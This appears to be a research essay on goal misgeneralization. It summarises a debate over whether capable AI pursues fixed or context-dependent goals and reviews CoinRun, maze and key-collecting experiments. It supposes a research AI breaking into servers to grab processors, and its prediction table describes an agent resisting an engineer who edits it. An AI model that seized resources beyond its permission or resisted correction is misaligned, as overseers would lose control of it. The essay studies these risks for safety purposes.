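In *context dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue with Gillen, mattmacdermott thinks that a highly capable AI must be able to work towards goals, but that which goal it pursues, if any, may depend on the context. Even while it pursues a goal, it may use consequentialism (choosing actions for their expected results) for some choices and not others.

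The main example is an AI that carries out a six-month research project in machine learning. It breaks the project into parts, chooses experiments for what they are likely to reveal, and changes its plans when they fail. It also knows enough to break into a server and take over more processors, which would help, but it never considers doing so. We can write its choice as:

a* = the option a in C(x) with the highest P(success | a)

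C(x) is the set of options that occur to the agent in situation x. Suppose it thinks of three experiments, which would give the project a 20, 30 and 50 per cent chance of success. Taking over the server would give the project an 80 per cent chance, but that option isn't in C(x), so the agent picks the experiment with a 50 per cent chance.

Gillen at first took this to be an agent with a rule against certain strategies. mattmacdermott had in mind an agent that has learned to combine humanlike research tactics in new ways, where taking over servers isn't one of those tactics. The two agents behave alike until somebody mentions taking over a server. The agent with the rule would still refuse, but the one that had never thought of it might well do it.

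Gillen doubts that such a convenient gap would last. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, look for ways to get it, and use it in the next step of their plan. An AI that could do original research would have learned this pattern in thousands of contexts. Gillen claims that any truly new six-month project would have more than ten parts that were more different from the AI's training data than searching for extra processors is. mattmacdermott did not have a refutation, though both agreed that they needed a better account of what "different" means.

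Later in the dialogue, mattmacdermott replies that what an AI can recall depends on how it learned the information. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name. Such a model would find it easier to plan a trick on Cruise that required knowing who his mother is than a trick on her that required knowing who her son is. Gillen answers that methods for finding missing knowledge, such as thinking of a hundred related things, work for almost any subject.

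They also disagree about whether such gaps would survive *reflection*, the agent's examination of its own thinking. mattmacdermott suggests that developers could train an AI to favour one scientist's style of research, which would change which ideas it had without giving it a new goal. Gillen expects that after six months, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this. In the comments, one reader hoped that developers could block higher-level reflection, citing the example of an accountant who worked for the Nazis for 40 years and thought only about accounting. The reply was that hard problems require people to reconsider their whole strategy occasionally.

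Neither has experiments to settle this. Gillen's argument seems strong on the choice of means, because looking for missing resources is a large part of research. It is weaker support for a goal that holds in all contexts, because an AI could take over a server to finish its project and stop seeking servers once the project was done.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong outcome, are relevant to this dispute. Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using networks that played simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by collecting a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always next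 to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it, because it had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin.

The agent behaved as if it had a stored goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level. But its network was feedforward and carried nothing from one move to the next, so any goal representation had to be in its weights or recomputed from the picture at every move. A habit of moving right and getting past obstacles would have produced the same behaviour, since every training level ran from left to right.

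A further test let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Training had also produced a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that picks moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An agent trying to maximise those estimates would have stopped at the wall. The critic was the nearest thing in the network to a measure of success, but it did not determine what the trained agent did.

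"Move right" doesn't fully describe the agent's behavior either. Even after training with the coin always at the end, the agent missed visible coins placed elsewhere less often than it would have missed invisible ones, so the coin had some influence on it.

Simple habits explain the behavior in mazes less well. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right-hand corner still went to that corner in new mazes when the cheese was elsewhere. Walls must often have forced it to walk away from the corner first, so a habit of going up and right would not have been enough. The corner may have been a target built into the weights. Mini and colleagues later found a target they could partly move in a similar network, and signs that the network's goals depended on context.

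In another game, the agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. This looks like a reflex towards anything key-shaped, but an agent with a stored goal of collecting keys could also mistake the pictures for keys.

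The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose can't distinguish between these explanations, because it only compares how well two models predict the agent's path. One model treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows a rule without a goal. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old location had a probability of more than 99.9 per cent of being an agent. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a probability of about 7 per cent. But a table that listed the next step towards the old location from every square would take the same path as a planner and get the same result. The definition also requires low reward without formally defining how low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes.

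### More varied training

Placing coins at random in a few training levels had already fixed most of the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. This supports the view that variety in training pushes agents towards what the reward measures, at least in a simple game. In the mazes, the agent kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

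Later research tries to make better use of rare but informative levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training, which maximises the average score, with training that minimises the largest *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end might lose all 10 points in that level. This would lower its average score by only 0.01, so ordinary training would do little to correct it, even though its largest regret would be the full 10 points.

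The same paper checks whether agents score low because they are competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers scored the trained agents by the proxy goal, which they had never used in training, on levels where the proxy and the true goal called for different behaviour. They concluded that the agents were still capable of pursuing the proxy. This is better evidence than a low score alone, but an agent with a habit that reliably led to the proxy would pass the same check.

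### Predictions for unfamiliar situations

The views differ more clearly when an agent meets something that training did not prepare it for.

| Unfamiliar situation | One fixed goal | Local goals that depend on context | Learned habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual route is blocked | Finds another route to the same outcome | Finds another route if the situation calls up the same goal | Repeats familiar moves, which may fail |
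| A new means becomes available | Uses it if it helps | Uses it only if it comes to mind in that context | Ignores it unless it resembles a familiar cue |
| The task ends | Keeps pursuing the goal | Takes up whatever goal the next situation calls up | Responds to the next cue |
| An engineer starts to edit the agent | Resists if it understands and can | Resists only if this threatens a goal that is active | Has no goal to protect |

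These predictions assume that the agent is competent enough to act on whatever goal it has. A useful test would be a CoinRun level where the agent has to go a long way left before it can reach the right-hand end. An agent that took the detour would probably have some representation of where it was going, while one that kept pushing against the obstacle would seem more likely to be moving right out of habit. Researchers would also have to vary the kind of task to find out how widely the goal applies, because a goal that guides the agent through every detour in CoinRun may have no influence anywhere else.

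An agent without a separate goal might be easier to correct, because it would have no fixed goal to defend, but that alone would not make it safe. Even in mattmacdermott's hopeful account of a research AI, the AI may learn some strategies its developers dislike, including breaking into servers, and the developers may not catch them all. Langosco and colleagues describe the danger of an agent using its competence to reach very bad outcomes. That danger also depends on what the agent does, not on how its network stores the aim.

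Habits may even be harder to check than a stored goal. An engineer who finds a separate goal can read it and perhaps replace it, but habits are spread through a network's weights, so she would have to test the agent in many situations. Even then, good results could mislead her. In the levels CoinRun's agent trained on, running to the right-hand end collected the coin, so success there didn't show whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or only to run right.
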